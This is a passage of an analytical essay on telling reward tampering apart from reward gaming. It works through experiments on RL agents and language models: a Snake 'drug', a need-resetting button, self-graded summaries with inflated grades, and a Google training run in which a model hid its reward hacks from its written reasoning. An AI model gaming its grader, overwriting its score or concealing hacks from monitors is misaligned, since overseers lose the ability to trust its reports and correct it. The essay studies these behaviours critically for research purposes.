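The program learns to run the script in all three cases, so the test reveals nothing if we look only at the finished policy. The speed of learning is more informative, because nine tenths of the original reinforcement came from the register. If the training records contain only the total reward, they will show a 10 every time the script ran, and no analysis of them can divide that total between the script's two effects. Distinguishing them requires cases where one effect occurs without the other, either by chance in the original training or because someone separates them afterwards.

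Everitt and colleagues argue that a program can't have an instrumental goal of influencing its reward function if a diagram of cause and effect has no path from its actions to that function. Finding a path isn't enough to show that the program has such a goal. Likewise, a program that had no access to its register in training can't have learned to overwrite it by being rewarded for doing so. If it did have access, we can conclude little until we know how the program used it.

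### A drug in a game of Snake

An early attempt to produce addiction in a program looks less like tampering than its description suggests. In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018), Q-learning programs played Snake, a game in which a snake grows as it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. The board was 8 × 8 squares, and the snake started at length 4. A healthy seed gave a reward of 20 and added 1 to the snake's length. A "drug" gave k times as much reward and added u to its length, so it brought a quick reward but left the snake less room to move.

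Behzadan and colleagues compared a worthless drug with two rewarding ones (k = 1.5 and u = 4, then k = 6 and u = 8), and repeated the training 20 times for each. The programs with the worthless drug scored significantly higher. Those with a rewarding drug ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant.

They also derived a condition that would guarantee addictive behaviour, (k − 1)/γ > n² − L, where n is the width of the board and L is the snake's starting length. Their last experiment didn't meet this condition, though they write that it did. The left side, (6 − 1)/0.9, is about 5.6, and the right side, 64 − 4, is 60. To meet the condition, the drug would have had to give more than 55 times as much reward as a seed.

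The experiment is based on Redish's model of addiction but leaves out its central assumption, a dopamine boost that learning can't cancel. Its drug is an object with a high reward, which a Q-learning program can learn to predict in full. The reward function works exactly as its designers wrote it, so eating the drug is at most gaming. Doing so is more like a rat drinking very sweet water than a rat taking cocaine.

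### A button that satisfies every need

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave programs a more direct way to reach their reward. The programs had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid. They earned one reward for reaching the goal and another modelled on hunger. Each program had three needs, which grew with time and fell when it saw something new, picked something up or opened a door. The total drive was the sum of the squares of these needs, and any fall in it earned a reward. All three needs began each episode at 0.5, so the total drive began at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

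In some runs, one of the program's seven actions was a button that reset all three needs to zero. Pressing it at the start gives a reward of 0.75. If the needs then grow by 1/160 a step, the drive ten steps later is 3 × (10/160)², or about 0.012. Pressing the button again only earns back the 0.012 that the program lost as the needs grew, so this part of the reward can never total more than 0.75 over an episode.

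The best policy would therefore press the button once or twice and still reach the goal. On 200 sample layouts, Metoyer found solutions worth at least 1.46, about twice what any policy could earn without reaching the goal. The programs nevertheless did very badly. They used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with 20 runs for each of four settings, which differed in how fast the needs grew and whether the algorithm used normalisation, a step that rescales the training signal within each batch.

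| Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Runs that solved the task: button works / does nothing | Share of actions spent on the button: works / does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 1 / 20 | 6.1% / 0.0% |
| 1/160 | Off | 0 / 20 | 9.6% / 8.1% |
| 1/40 | On | 1 / 11 | 27.0% / 0.0% |
| 1/40 | Off | 0 / 20 | 18.9% / 1.9% |

In a second task, no run out of 20 succeeded with a working button, and all 20 succeeded without one.

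Metoyer classes pressing the button as tampering with the reward function's input. That seems right as a description of how pressing produced reward, because the needs were supposed to fall only when something happened in the grid. It is less clear that the reward signal strengthened the pressing, because a program that chose its actions at random would press 14.3 per cent of the time, and the trained programs pressed less than that when their needs grew slowly.

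The runs with a dead button are an imperfect link-cutting test. Pressing fell to almost nothing in two of the settings, but partly because those programs learned more of the task and had no reason to waste moves, so we can't tell from the fall alone how much reinforcement the pressing had lost. The case for tampering is strongest when the needs grew quickly, since those programs pressed more often than chance. Early in training, with normalisation on, they spent 71 per cent of their actions on the button. With slow-growing needs the early figure was 25 per cent, so the reward may have reinforced pressing there too before the rate fell.

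Metoyer's untested explanation is that even random pressing kept the needs so low that the programs collected most of the available relief, and that these frequent small rewards masked the rare reward for reaching the goal. Adding a penalty for each press changed the outcome. With slow growth and normalisation on, 3 of 20 runs solved the task at a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 did at 0.1. Metoyer had predicted that the programs would keep tampering at 0.1. This was one of 9 hypotheses, out of 23, that the experiments did not support.

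Some programs without a working button found another exploit, repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again because each pick-up satisfied a need. With normalisation on, this happened in 18 of 20 runs when the needs grew by 1/30 a step and in none when they grew by 1/160. This is gaming, since the program really did pick up a key each time and the evaluator responded as designed. The reward for each pick-up sustained the behaviour, even though the programs lost reward overall because the other two needs stayed high.

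### Language models that grade themselves

The cleanest link-cutting test so far involves language models. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) gave two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in a sentence. An automatic measure scored the summaries against reference summaries.

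The training had three versions, each lasting 500 rounds. In the control version, the reward was the true score. In the "honest" version, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "selfgrade" version, the grade was the reward. The last two versions used the same prompts and differed only in whether the grade determined the reward.

With that link in place, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while its true score stayed near 0.05. In the control version, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average true score. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when it wasn't. So the models overrated their summaries even without the link to reward, and the link added about 0.37. Some of this increase probably came from worse summaries rather than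 higher grades.

Inflation was lower for film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting think ambiguous tasks encourage grade inflation. Part of the difference arises because a grade can't exceed 1. Mistral still got 75 per cent of its sums right when it graded itself, so its inflation on that task could be at most 0.25.

This is tampering, provided we count the grading step as part of the evaluator. A defender of the models could call it gaming, since the code that turned the grade into a reward worked perfectly. But the designers wanted more than a high number. They wanted the grade to depend on the quality of the answer. The normal route was broken because the model supplied the grade itself, and training strengthened high grades whether or not the answer was any good.

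It is very simple tampering, because the models only had to write a higher number where the prompt asked for one. Metoyer cites a more elaborate case from Denison and colleagues (2024), in which language models trained in environments they could game went on to tamper with their own reward. More recently, Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon model tried in rare cases to game its grading during training.

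### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

The criterion already allows for intentions in people who plan, such as Portenoy's patient. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can include a stated aim. But training shapes the reasoning, and reward can change it, so a stated aim is not a substitute for the training history.

Google found this in a small training run that was not part of any production model. According to Dragan and Popa, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common, while words about hacking became 61 per cent less common. The share of hacks that went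 unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

To see how misleading this could be, suppose the model produced 100 hacks at the start and 126 at the end. (The 26 per cent refers to features of solutions and not to a count of hacks, so this is only an illustration.)

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks that the model mentions | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks that it doesn't mention | 11 | 46 |
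| Total | 100 | 126 |

Hacking rose by 25%, but counting only the hacks disclosed in the model's output would show a 10% drop.

Google also had a comparison that works like a link-cutting test. In a similar run, once the reasoning was hidden from whatever applied the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty had reinforced not mentioning shortcuts. The evidence is only one small run and one comparison, though. "Reward hacking" also covers both gaming and tampering, so the figures don't show which the model was hiding.

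A model's stated intent is therefore weak evidence, and the absence of one is weaker still. If a model writes that it will change its score and then does so, we have some reason to believe it was following a plan. But we learn little if it writes nothing of the kind, particularly if its training penalised such remarks.

### What outsiders would need to know

Suppose a language model already in public use overwrites a file that holds its score on a test. Several training histories could lead to this, and the right verdict depends on which one did.

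| What happened before | Verdict |
|---|---|
| In training, the model overwrote such files and got more reward | Tampering |
| The model learned to imitate text in which someone else did this | Not tampering, unless reward later strengthened the habit |
| Reward strengthened other shortcuts, and the habit spread to this one | Unclear |
| The model worked out a plan to raise its score | Tampering, if the plan guided what it did |

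In the second case, as with Butlin's copied program, the model overwrites the file because doing so matched its training text, not because it ever raised a reward. The third case, which resembles the finding by Denison and colleagues, is the hardest for the criterion to handle. If the model has never before overwritten a score, no reward can have strengthened that particular act. We could describe what training reinforced broadly, as "doing whatever raises the score", or narrowly, as a set of unrelated tricks. The same problem of choosing a description came up with the rat's reward circuit. Here, the model's behaviour in new situations is probably the best evidence for which description to use.

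To tell these histories apart, we would need to know what the designers meant the evaluator to measure and whether the model could reach the evaluator, or the information it used, during training. We would also need records of how often the model did something similar and how much reward followed. Ideally, we would also be able to retrain the model with one link cut. Because training involves chance, retraining it once might not be enough. Metoyer used 20 runs for each setting and published the code and results, but that was for small programs in a grid.

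Few outsiders can do any of this with a leading commercial model. They can usually prompt it and watch what it does, but the training records and the evaluator belong to the company, and retraining would be far too expensive for most of them. Even the useful comparison in Google's report was possible only because the company already had both runs and chose to describe them.
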